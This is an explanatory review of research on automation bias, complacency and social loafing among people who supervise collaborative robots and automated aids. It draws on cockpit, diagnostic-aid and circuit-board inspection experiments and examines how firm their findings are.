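# Automation bias in the human supervision of collaborative robots and its effects on workers' judgement

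## What automation bias is and what supervising a collaborative robot involves

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the lack of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself, and to make errors as a result. Much of the early research on it came from aircraft cockpits, and later work found it in radiology and other medical settings. Factories are another place to look for it, because a growing number of workers there share a bench with a collaborative robot, or cobot, which works next to people instead of behind a fence. The person beside the cobot usually has their own job to do and must also notice when the robot gets something wrong.

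A worker assembling customised keyboards may work with a cobot that collects the 40 keys for each keyboard and sets them out in the order in which they go in. If one of the keys is wrong, the worker may fit it anyway, even with an assembly manual on the bench. *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* (Wolffgramm, Corporaal and Groen, 2025) describes a laboratory study that closely reproduced this situation with Dutch students and a working cobot, in which many of the students took the wrong keys.

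The worker here makes a commission error, which means acting on a machine's wrong output or advice. The cobot's placing a key in the next position is in effect an instruction to fit that key now, and the worker follows it. In an omission error, the worker misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a robot arm inspects circuit boards and marks each defect it finds in red, then passes the boards to a human inspector. If it leaves a scratch unmarked, the inspector may see no mark and let the board through. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an experiment based on this situation. The two kinds of error can overlap when a machine's output is an object rather than a message, because a cobot that lays out a wrong key has also failed to warn anyone about it.

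The *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed assessment of advanced AI, defines automation bias in its glossary as the tendency to rely on automated systems "without sufficient scrutiny of their outputs" (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Its main text defines the bias more narrowly, as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The report adds that in aviation and in monitoring tasks, the bias has led people both to overlook what a system failed to flag and to follow its incorrect advice.

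The narrower wording requires that contradictory information exist, a condition the glossary leaves out. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) treat this condition as part of the concept. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction while the flight instruments visibly disagree with it may be showing automation bias, but if nothing contradicts the instruction, the pilot has simply received bad information. Both factory examples meet the condition, since the keyboard worker had the manual and the participants in the circuit-board experiment had a picture of a defect-free board next to the ones they were judging. If the key had looked right but had a hidden crack, fitting it would not have been automation bias.

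Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors that people make under an unreasonable workload. That exception is relevant in a factory, where the robot may set the pace. If the next part arrives before anyone could have compared the last one with the manual, the pace is at fault, not the worker's judgement.

They then divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without consulting the evidence against it. In the strong form, the person has seen that evidence and follows the machine anyway. For example, a worker who never opens the manual shows the weak form, while one who opens it, sees that the key does not match and still fits it because they assume the robot must be right shows the strong form. The two look identical from the outside because both workers fit the same wrong key into the keyboard.

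### Other names for the same behaviour

In the two robot experiments, Wolffgramm and colleagues looked for "automation-induced complacency" and Cymek and colleagues looked for "social loafing". A literature search for "automation bias" alone could therefore miss both experiments.

Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less than its reliability warrants, so that people miss its failures or notice them late. It concerns how someone monitors the machine, whereas automation bias concerns what they rely on and the errors that follow. A worker can be complacent for a month without any visible effect if the robot makes no mistakes in that time. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to both. They found complacency where manual tasks compete with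 the automated task for a person's attention, conditions much like those of someone assembling keyboards next to a cobot.

Automation bias and complacency overlap most clearly in omission errors, because a worker who has stopped looking cannot see what the robot missed. They also overlap in the weak form of automation bias, which Jovchevski and colleagues say resembles complacency. The strong form is less like complacency, because a worker who defers to the robot against the evidence may have been watching it closely the whole time.

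Social loafing means putting less effort into a task done in a team than into the same task done alone. Cymek and colleagues drew on research on human teams to study whether it also occurs when the teammate is a robot. Their explanation is therefore based on motivation, whereas research on complacency focuses on attention.

These studies are still relevant to automation bias because they look for much the same behaviour, in which a worker lets through an error that the machine made or failed to flag, despite having the means to find it. That finding stands even if the researchers are wrong about the cause. However, studies of loafing and studies of complacency tend to use different experiments. A test of loafing has to compare people in a team with people on their own, whereas a test of complacency can count how many of the machine's failures a person misses. That count does not show how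 many the person would have missed anyway.

### What a cobot is

Conventional industrial robots work apart from people because they are dangerous. Cymek and colleagues give the example of the large single-arm robots that handle car bodies, whose payload and speed pose a serious risk to anyone nearby. According to EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, cobots exert less force, carry lighter loads, have a shorter working range and move more slowly than traditional robots. But they cost less, and a factory can install them and move them to another job more easily. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, defines cobots by functions that limit their power and force, which allow them to operate alongside people.

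None of this protects the product. The safety functions that EU-OSHA lists respond to a person: the robot stops when somebody comes too close, or when the arm touches somebody. A wrong key triggers nothing. In a robot that runs on fixed programming, a mistake in the program will also come back every time the program runs, until someone notices it. (Some cobots now use machine learning and computer vision as well, and their mistakes may be less regular.)

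Cobots are not yet common. In the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, as EU-OSHA reports, 10% of respondents in industry said they used them in their workplace. What those workers do with the robot varies a good deal. Onnasch and Roesler (2020), in *A Taxonomy to Structure and Analyze Human–Robot Interaction*, complained that the variety of robots and settings makes it hard to compare findings or to generalise from them. EU-OSHA follows Onnasch and co-authors in dividing shared work into three forms:

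- **Coexistence.** The person and the robot share a space but not a task, as when a worker passes a mail-delivery robot in a hallway.
- **Cooperation.** They pursue the same goal through separate tasks. A robot picks out parts, and a worker assembles them.
- **Collaboration.** They divide up the steps of one task in time and space, for instance by lifting a heavy object together and moving it into position.

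The form of shared work determines what a worker could rely on too much. In coexistence this is only the robot's movement, and a worker who doesn't watch it risks a collision. In cooperation the worker receives parts or marks on a circuit board from the robot and can accept them without looking. The keyboard bench and the circuit-board inspection are both examples of cooperation. Collaboration carries both risks. Cymek and colleagues make a similar distinction for social loafing, which they expect in cooperation and collaboration but not in coexistence, where there is no shared task.

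Most of the evidence needed concerns cooperation and collaboration, but most cobots are not yet used in those ways. EU-OSHA, citing the International Federation of Robotics, classes the majority of current applications as coexistence, in which people and robots work side by side on independent or sequential tasks. That classification is a little doubtful for sequential tasks, because a worker who takes over a piece after the robot has tightened its screws still depends on those screws.

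### What the worker supervises

Supervising a robot means watching its actions or checking its output, with the power to correct or stop it. A worker at a cobot bench watches the arm to stay out of its way and to see whether it is doing the right thing, and checks what it delivers. When something goes wrong, such as a missing part or a sequence that fails to start, the worker has to work out what happened and deal with it, and can pause or reset the robot.

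EU-OSHA states that an operator must be able to stop the robot with a single action. If a safety function fails, the robot must come to a safe stop, and it may resume autonomous operation only after the operator deliberately restarts it from outside the shared space. In Wolffgramm and colleagues' keyboard experiment, participants started and stopped each of the cobot's task modules by hand and changed its program whenever the keyboard type changed. All of them could pause the arm, and some could also alter its speed, take tasks back from it or edit its programs.

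Much of the job of supervising a collaborative robot is waiting for something to go wrong. In *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, Hopko, Wang and Mehta (2022) reviewed 61 experimental studies of people who share a workspace with robots. They describe the human role in many automated factories as passive and supervisory, in which the machine handles the uniform cases and the person watches for abnormal ones and compensates for them. These abnormal cases tend to be harder and less predictable. Hopko and colleagues warn that this role erodes situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening in the work system, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A worker who has lost track of the robot's state will find it harder to take over from it.

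Unlike the operator of a fully automated line, who may have little to do except monitor, a cobot worker has other work to do. The keyboard worker has 40 keys to fit and seven and a half minutes for each keyboard. Checking the robot competes with that work, and a check that finds nothing wrong leaves no visible result.

### When a missed error counts as bias

People miss errors even when they work without a robot. In the circuit-board experiment, participants who worked alone, without a robot's marks to guide them, overlooked about a fifth of the defects. An error missed while working with a robot is therefore evidence of automation bias only if the same people, or similar people, catch more errors of that kind unaided.

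An old cockpit experiment shows how much this comparison can change the picture. As Jovchevski and colleagues recount it, Mosier and co-workers reported in 1992 on pilots in a simulator who faced an engine fire while an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of them did so. But a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist made the same mistake. What one can put down to the automation is the difference, 50 percentage points, and not the full 75. (The aid in this case was a cockpit system, not a robot.)

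Of the two robot experiments, the one by Cymek and colleagues meets this standard better. It compared how two groups of similar people, one with the robot's marks and one without, handled the same defects. Wolffgramm and colleagues had each participant assemble keyboards first by hand and then with the cobot, but in the manual session the participants collected their own keys. The comparison therefore covers speed and the quality of the finished keyboards, but not how many misplaced keys the same people would have caught if no robot had laid them out. This makes the experiment rather weaker evidence for automation bias, although it is a vivid example of it.

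The comparison with unaided work also shows that relying on a machine's output is often sensible. The robot in the circuit-board experiment marked 91 of 96 defects, while people working alone found about 80%, or 77. An inspector who accepted the robot's marks without looking at any boards would therefore have found more defects than a careful inspector with no robot. But the human inspector is there to find the five defects the robot missed, and an inspector who only accepts its marks will find none of them.

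Reliance on a machine is excessive when it is greater than the machine's reliability, the share of cases in which it is right, can justify. How much reliance is justified depends on the work. A wrong key can be removed with a screwdriver, while a soldering fault may cause a short circuit, so a robot with the same error rate in both jobs may need only a quick glance in the first and a full inspection in the second. People also rely too little on machines, ignoring or switching off ones that are usually right.

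Trust differs from reliance in being an attitude rather than a behaviour. Hopko and colleagues report that operators who trust a cobot more tend to give it more tasks and supervise it less. However, slides from the National Academies, the scientific advisory bodies of the United States, describe the correlation between trust in automation and dependence on it as positive but often low, and advise against using trust as a stand-in for dependence. Yet trust was the human factor measured most often in the studies Hopko and colleagues reviewed, in 20 of the 61, and questionnaires were the usual way of measuring people's states. Few of the studies showed how those states affected the work. Much of the cobot literature therefore records how people feel about the robot without establishing how carefully they check it.

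## Why people check reliable machines less

Most of what researchers know about how carefully people check machines comes from experiments at computer screens. In a simulated cockpit or control room, software can record every reading a person opens and every fault they miss, which is much harder to do at a factory bench. Most of this research comes no closer to cobots than a simulated robot arm, but it has produced the leading explanation of automation bias, which is about where people direct their attention. A rival explanation, from research on human teams, is about how much effort people think their own contribution is worth.

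### How attention leaves the machine

Parasuraman and Manzey present the attention explanation as a model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. The model starts from the person, the machine and the situation. Some people are more willing than others to leave a machine unchecked, some machines give them more reason to, and some jobs leave little time for checking.

Suppose a worker has to fit parts that a cobot hands over and also check the robot. The fitting visibly stops if the worker neglects it, but the robot carries on without supervision and is usually right, so the worker's attention drifts towards the fitting. Skipping a check saves a little time, and the check would almost certainly have found nothing wrong. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes this as a feedback loop. Correct outputs raise trust,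 trust reduces the effort people put into checking, and the lack of any bad result encourages them to reduce it further. The loop runs longer without interruption when the machine is more reliable.

When the machine fails, the worker is looking elsewhere or looks at the part without really taking it in. In this model, the same shift of attention leads to both omission and commission errors.

A second loop works in the opposite direction, because someone who discovers a failure trusts the machine less and checks it more. Manzey and colleagues expected this effect to be much stronger than the first, but it occurs only if the worker discovers the failure. If a wrong part leaves the bench unnoticed and turns up weeks later at a customer's, the worker may never hear about it, and as far as they know the robot has made no mistakes.

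Even diligent, well-trained workers may check a reliable machine less. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs in experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

### Three tasks at once

The best-known evidence for the model predates it by about twenty years. In the early 1990s Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America studied whether cockpit automation makes people worse at noticing failures, and whether the pattern of earlier failures matters. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the method in detail. The journal article, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), reports two experiments with 40 people in all.

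In the experiment described in the 1992 report, 24 adults sat in front of a monitor that showed three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the middle of one window. In another, they pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main ones at a set level. The third window showed four temperature and pressure gauges, which a computer monitored. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one of the pointers moved off centre. If the computer detected this, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If the computer missed it, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

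For half the participants, the computer caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 (88%) or 9 (56%, though later accounts give 52%). For the other half, it alternated between the two rates from one block to the next. The researchers told all the participants that the computer was not completely reliable and that they would have to catch whatever it missed. They also told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

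In the first ten minutes the two groups did not differ significantly. After about 20 minutes the people with the steady computer were doing much worse, and the gap widened over the four half-hour sessions. On average they caught 33% of the faults that the computer missed, against 82% for the people whose computer alternated. Both groups had caught most faults when they monitored the gauges without the computer's help beforehand, so ability did not explain the difference. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched off the computer's fault detection. The people who had worked with the steady computer improved but did not catch up with the others.

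The computer's reliability made no significant difference. People whose computer missed seven faults in every ten minutes did about as badly as people whose computer missed two, as long as the number stayed constant. This does not fit well with the simple idea that people check a machine less because it is good. Parasuraman and colleagues explain the result with the psychologist Ellen Langer's concept of "premature cognitive commitment", a mindset that forms when somebody first encounters a device and hardens each time the device behaves in the same way. On this account, people make up their minds about a machine that performs consistently, even if it performs fairly poorly. However, the experiment had only about six people at each constant level of reliability, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. In another experiment, in 1993, May and co-workers varied the level and found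 that people caught more failures when the machine was less reliable, although they still caught fewer than people working by hand.

The second experiment removed the joystick and fuel tasks. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of the faults the computer missed, however reliable it was. Parasuraman and colleagues interpreted the two results to mean that people become complacent only when they have another task to do.

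That would also explain an earlier failure to find it. In 1989 Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone had people watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours, with or without a computer that warned them of aircraft on course to collide. The computer failed twice, once early in the session and once late. If complacency builds up over time, people with the computer should have handled the late failure badly, but they did as well as people without it. Watching the display was their only task. (Two failures per session also gave the experiment few chances to detect a difference.)

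A factory would soon remove a cobot that made an error every five minutes, as the better of the two steady computers did. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Parasuraman tested more realistic conditions, using a 30-minute session in which the automation failed only once. When people also had the other tasks to do, only about half of them noticed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. Most people noticed it when watching the gauges was their only task. Failures are normally rare in factories, so this small experiment is arguably a better guide to factory work than the more famous experiment of 1993.

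In all of these studies the machine failed by giving no alert, so people could only make omission errors. In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a simulated flight task to measure both omission errors and errors in which people followed a wrong instruction. Some student participants had only the instruments, while others also had a computer that monitored the instruments and told them what to do. The researchers told them that the instruments were always right and that the computer was very reliable but not perfect. People with the computer responded to 59% of the events it failed to report, while people without it responded to 97%. When the computer gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, people followed it about 65% of the time. However, the participants were students at a screen with nothing real at stake.

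### Can it be sensible to check less?

Checking takes time, and a check on a machine that is nearly always right nearly always wastes it. Say that the machine is wrong in a share *p* of cases, that a check catches an error with probability *d*, that an error which gets through costs *L*, and that the check itself costs *c*. A check is then worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

In an example with invented figures, a worker at the keyboard bench takes two seconds to glance at a key and catches nine out of ten wrong keys. A wrong key takes a minute to remove and replace. Glancing at every key therefore saves time only if the robot is wrong more than about 3.7% of the time. If the robot is wrong once in a hundred keys, a worker who never looks will finish sooner. But if a wrong key that reaches the customer loses the company the equivalent of an hour, checking is worthwhile even when the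 robot is wrong only once in 1,600 keys.

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this reasoning to object to the whole literature on complacency. A person watching several things at once cannot look at all of them all the time, so they will miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

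The 1993 experiments counted missed faults but did not compare where people looked with where they should have looked, and the instructions told people to favour the other tasks. Two results still make a purely rational explanation difficult. A computer that misses seven faults in ten minutes is well worth watching, yet people with such a computer missed most of its failures. And if they had moved their attention to the joystick and the fuel because it was more useful there, they should have done better at those tasks than the people with the alternating computer. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference, so the shift in attention does not seem to have helped, though the measures of those tasks may have been too coarse to show a benefit.

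*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides a benchmark for a flight simulation of this kind by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model gives mixed evidence of complacency. People with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than they could have, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should make it worse. In this model, the best way to divide attention is also the same whatever the machine's reliability, which contradicts the simple calculation for the keyboard bench. How often people should have looked evidently depends a good deal on which penalties are counted.

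### Looking but not seeing

Manzey and colleagues built the benchmark into the task. Fifty-six engineering students in Germany supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which faults occurred from time to time. For three-quarters of the students, an automated aid named each fault, such as a leaking or blocked valve. The readings that could confirm or refute this diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and each click revealed one reading for ten seconds. Because every fault had its own pattern of symptoms, the researchers could list the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, usually between two and four, and count how many of them the student opened before ordering a repair.

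The students had passed a test on the system, and the researchers had warned them to check each diagnosis. On average they opened 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this share stayed stable over two hours of work with the aid. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary, which Manzey and colleagues regard as an improvement in efficiency. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, then, much of the decline in checking was not a failing. The students did check slightly less when checking took more work, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex.

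The aid gave a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Of those 18, 11 had opened every reading they needed, and each reading showed plainly that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because something did not fit, while students who missed it spent the same time per reading as when the aid had been right. Those who missed it seem to have kept up the routine of checking after they had stopped thinking about what the readings meant. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at.

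Time per reading is indirect evidence, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, then asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it had been much lower. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar trouble.

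Four students is a small number, and because they were questioned after making their decision, some may have read the figure correctly and then misremembered it to fit what they had decided. Even so, the results are hard to fit into Jovchevski and colleagues' division of automation bias into a weak and a strong form. The four had consulted the evidence, which rules out the weak form, but they had not knowingly overruled it, as the strong form requires. Only one of the eleven could report the contradiction and had still sided with the aid, and he could give no clear reason.

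The second experiment also tested the two feedback loops. Half the students met a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. Only two of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail, so discovering a single failure evidently made students much less likely to accept a later one. Their trust recovered slowly, over 15 to 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking, measured by clicks, stayed nearly complete throughout. A questionnaire alone would have given the false impression that they were relaxing.

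The evidence for the other loop was weaker. If correct outputs gradually reduce checking, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses should have accepted the wrong one more often than students who had seen five. Among those with no earlier experience of failure, three of 22 accepted it after 20 correct diagnoses and six of 22 after five. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the model's prediction. Checking may decline very early, during training with an aid that never fails. Or an afternoon may be too short to test a process that takes months in a real job, a limitation that Manzey and colleagues acknowledge.

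### How much of the work the machine does

People are not necessarily more easily misled by a machine that does more of the job. Manzey and colleagues compared an aid that only named the fault, one that also listed the repairs, and one that carried out the repairs once the student had confirmed them. Students with the third aid accepted its diagnoses sooner and skipped more steps in the most laborious checks, but they were no more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis (five of 14 did, against six and seven in the other groups).

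*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment that had a different result. Participants used a simulated robot arm, based on one that astronauts steer through three camera views, a difficult task that takes a lot of practice. Some steered by hand, some followed an orange line that showed the right path, and some had an autopilot that followed the line for them. On the seventh trial the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. The autopilot gave the best results when the line was right and the worst when it was wrong. Wickens compares this to a felled tree, which falls harder the taller it is. The line alone had also improved results, and it did little harm when it was wrong.

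The discrepancy may come from what people had to do to notice the error. Students with the life-support system had to open readings and confirm a diagnosis whichever aid they had, so even the most automated version kept them involved. The autopilot kept the arm moving towards the table without any action from the operator. A cobot that keeps going unless somebody intervenes resembles the autopilot more than the diagnostic aid. Still, the robot arm was on a screen, and its operator had no bench work of their own.

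### Is "complacency" only a label?

A second objection is to the word "complacency" itself. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific one. They argue that the concept replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute it, and that people easily apply it to situations it was never meant for.

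NASA's coding manual for aviation incidents, as quoted by Parasuraman and colleagues, defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Saying that a worker missed a wrong part because of complacency explains nothing if the missed part is the only sign of complacency. It also blames the worker's character and ignores the pace of the line and the position of the parts tray.

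Parasuraman and two colleagues replied to this line of criticism in 2008 by defending the related concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure each of these through behaviour, bodily signals and questionnaires, and that each is distinct from task performance. This is a fair answer for those three concepts but less so for complacency, because in 1993 the only sign of complacency was the performance it was supposed to explain.

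The life-support experiments are a better answer to the objection that the concept cannot be refuted. Researchers recorded which readings each student opened separately from whether the student accepted the wrong diagnosis. They could therefore test the claim that people go wrong because they stop checking, and it turned out to be false for 11 of the 18 students in the first experiment. Recording which readings students open also fits Dekker and Hollnagel's own recommendation that researchers spend less time on uncertain states of mind and more on what people do.

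People may monitor reliable automation less without feeling satisfied. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a neural-network simulation of a person working with automation. The simulation reproduces the decline in monitoring, the effects of steady reliability and of a more complex task, and the recovery when people periodically take back control. This does not show that people work in the same way, but if a network with no attitudes behaves like the 1993 participants, their behaviour is poor evidence that they were self-satisfied.

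The label is mostly harmless as a description of how someone monitors a machine, but it becomes a problem when investigators list it as a cause in an accident report.

### When a partner makes one's effort seem pointless

The motivational explanation starts from evidence that people try less hard when they think others are sharing the work. In 1979 Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked students to shout as loudly as they could, alone and in groups. Groups make less noise than their members would make separately, but this could be because people get in each other's way. To rule this out, the researchers used blindfolds and headphones to make some students believe they were shouting with others when they were alone. These students made 82% as much noise with one supposed partner as when they thought they were alone, and 74% as much with five. Nobody was getting in their way,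 so they must have been trying less hard.

Social loafing is the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. Steven Karau and Kipling Williams reviewed 78 studies of it in 1993 and explained it with the collective effort model. In this model, people work hard to the extent that they expect their effort to improve their own performance, their performance to affect the group's result, and that result to bring them something they value. The model multiplies these expectations, so if any of them is close to zero, effort is too. Someone who cares a great deal about the product may still stop trying if they think their part makes no difference to it.

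People expect their own effort to matter less when they have a good partner. If the robot has already found nearly every defect, another careful look will rarely change anything. Effort also falls when nobody can tell who contributed what, because individuals can then be neither praised nor blamed for their work. Both conditions are present in a final inspection where the robot and the worker produce a single joint result. All of this evidence comes from human teams, and some of the reasons people loaf may not apply when the partner is a machine. For example, people sometimes hold back because they suspect that their teammates are doing the same, but they are unlikely to suspect this of a robot. Cymek and colleagues tested whether people also loaf with a robot partner in their circuit-board experiment.

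Loafing overlaps with the sensible saving of effort in the checking formula, because in both cases people do less when they expect less from doing more. But the formula counts the harm to everybody, while a person who loafs counts only the consequences for themselves. Suppose a faulty circuit board would ruin the customer's machine, but nobody could trace it back to the inspector. The inspector should check the board according to the formula, but the collective effort model predicts that they won't.

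Social loafing is harder to reconcile with the 1993 experiments. People whose only task was to watch the gauges shared it with a computer that caught most of the faults. If sharing the task made them loaf, they should have left the work to the computer, but they caught nearly all the faults it missed. However, each person worked alone at a computer that recorded every key they pressed, so their contribution was easy to identify. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that redundancy alone causes loafing, but it provides little evidence about what happens when nobody can identify who did the checking.

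### What to expect beside a cobot

A worker who assembles parts next to a cobot works under most of the conditions in the attention model. The assembly competes with the robot for attention, the robot repeats the same task for hours, and it rarely makes mistakes. If the model is right, the worker should miss more mistakes when the assembly is difficult or rushed, and fewer soon after catching one. The worker's checking should recover almost completely if somebody else takes over the assembly.

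Where the robot puts the parts should matter too. Wickens uses a formula for where people look:

chance of looking at a place = salience − effort + expectancy + value

How often a worker looks at a place depends on its salience (how much it stands out), the effort of looking there, expectancy (how likely the worker thinks it is that something will happen there) and value (how much the task it serves matters). When a cobot has been right for weeks, expectancy falls. If the worker also has to turn around to see its tray, they may rarely look, however important they think the parts are.

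If motivation is the main cause, relieving workers of assembly work will not help. A worker who only inspects pieces that a very good robot has already inspected should still put in less effort than one who inspects alone, particularly if no record shows who passed which piece. Requiring workers to sign for each piece should then make a clear difference. The attention account gives less reason to expect signing to help a worker who is also busy with assembly, since it does not give them more time to look.

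A worker who weighs the consequences of errors should check soldered joints more closely than keys. If workers check both equally closely, they either are not following the formula or do not know how serious the errors are.

These are harder to tell apart on the factory floor because a worker can look at a part without seeing it. If a camera recorded a worker picking up every part and turning it over, a supervisor might reasonably conclude that the worker had checked them all. More than half of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the first life-support experiment would have passed that test. To find out whether a worker has really seen a part, someone has to ask about it straight away or slip in a wrong one.

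On all of these accounts, workers are poorly placed to notice when a robot gets worse without any sign. Tan and colleagues call this silent reliability degradation, and point out that people have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while they work. A worker who once watched the robot closely has since moved their attention to the assembly, and a worker who is loafing has no reason to start trying. Carefully calculating how much to check does not help much either, because the worker relies on how often the robot was wrong before it developed a fault such as a slipping gripper.

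## Inspecting products after a robot has checked them

An inspector whose only job is to check what a robot has already checked has no second task competing for their attention. The attention model therefore predicts few problems, while the theory of social loafing predicts that the inspector will make less effort. In the circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues, people who worked after the robot missed more defects than people who worked alone, even though they searched for as long and looked at as much of each board. Neither theory easily explains both results.

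### The circuit-board experiment

The researchers, at the Technische Universität Berlin, recruited 44 students and kept the results of 42. They excluded two who had worked with the robot, one who regularly handled electronic parts and one who had evidently misunderstood the task. The published averages imply that 20 students remained in the group with the robot and 22 in the group working alone.

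Every participant first watched a demonstration in which a robot arm called Panda held a webcam in its gripper and moved over a tray of nine circuit boards, pausing about ten centimetres above each one as if to photograph it. The participant then sat at a computer behind a partition, where they could hear the arm but not see it. The researchers told one group that Panda would give them its results to double-check, and the other group that Panda was inspecting a different set of boards. Panda did not actually inspect any boards, and the researchers had prepared its results in advance, but none of the students voiced any doubts. The participants did not share a workspace with the arm, so the study is evidence about a robot partner and only indirectly about cobots.

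Both groups inspected the same 320 images of circuit boards, four at a time, in four blocks of 80. Each block contained 24 defects: cracked capacitors, surface scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurry except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each board a person uncovered and how long they spent on it. People in the robot group also saw a red mark around each defect that Panda had supposedly found. They had to mark any defects it had missed and remove any misplaced marks. The work took about 90 minutes, and nobody was told how well they were doing.

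The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks. In the fourth, it marked 19 and missed five. People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects (85%), while people working after the robot found 3.30 (66%).

Contrary to their expectations, Cymek and colleagues found no significant evidence that the robot group searched less of each board, searched faster or slackened more as the session went on. Both groups uncovered about nine-tenths of each board, and both sped up from roughly 19 seconds per image in the first block to 11 in the last two. In a questionnaire afterwards, both groups said they had put a lot of effort into the search, done a very good job and felt responsible for it.

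The researchers suggest that people in the robot group went through the movements of searching but thought less about what they saw, like the students in the life-support experiments who looked without taking in the information. This is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after their own prediction had failed, and the experiment did not measure mental effort, which they propose a future study could do by recording electrical activity in the brain. Their statistical tests of area and search time also left out the fourth block, when the robot began to miss things, so they only compare how people searched while it was perfect. The average search times in the fourth block look similar too, however.

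### How firm the result is

Cymek and colleagues report a p-value of .029 for the difference in defects found, below the usual threshold of .05. This does not quite match their reported test statistic, Z = −1.83, which corresponds to a p-value of about .07 if the test allows for a difference in either direction (two-sided) and about .034 if it allows only for the predicted one (one-sided). The reported effect size implies a Z of about −1.89, which gives .029 in a one-sided test. The test therefore appears to have been one-sided, with a small error in the printed Z. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted that people with the robot would do worse. But most readers will assume the test was two-sided, and in a two-sided test the result narrowly misses the threshold.

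The size of the effect is also uncertain. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a true difference of between 0.1 and 1.8 defects out of five, so the robot may have had almost no effect or about twice the effect observed. Results also varied more in the robot group, with a standard deviation of 1.59 against 0.92. Some inspectors in that group probably did as well as anyone working alone, while others probably missed most of the five defects.

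The researchers chose a sample that could detect large differences between the groups. The finding that both groups searched equally long and thoroughly therefore rules out only a large drop in effort. A smaller drop could have gone undetected in the tests and still caused the robot group to miss some defects.

Laboratory experiments may also understate the effect, because people tend to work harder when they think somebody is evaluating them. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the researchers expect a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback, and call for tests with skilled workers in real workplaces. They may be right, but their own experiment offers little support, since effort did not fall significantly faster in the robot group than in the other.

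### What the missed defects add up to

Customers care about how many defects both the robot and the person miss. Cymek and colleagues do not calculate this, so the figures below are calculated from their results, assuming that people leave the robot's correct marks in place.

| Who inspects the boards | Defects missed out of 96 |
|---|---|
| One person alone, who finds 80% | about 19 |
| The robot alone | 5 |
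| The robot, then a person who finds 66% of what it missed, as in the experiment | about 1.7 |
| The robot, then a person who finds 85% of what it missed, as people did alone | about 0.8 |

(For people working alone, Cymek and colleagues print an average of 19.27 defects found "out of 96". This must be the number missed, or else the number found in each block of 24. Either reading gives the 80% that they state.)

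Working after the robot roughly doubles the number of missed defects, from 0.8 to 1.7. A person and robot together still miss less than a tenth of what one person misses alone. The advantage is smaller in the fourth block, where the robot found 19 of 24 defects and so was no better than a person. The pair still missed 1.7 defects there, while one person alone would have missed nearly five.

Two mediocre checks can be good together if they are independent. If the first finds a share *a* of the defects and the second a share *b*, together they find

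1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of two inspectors who each find 70% of defects. Together they find 91%, and a third inspector of the same ability would raise this to 97.3%.

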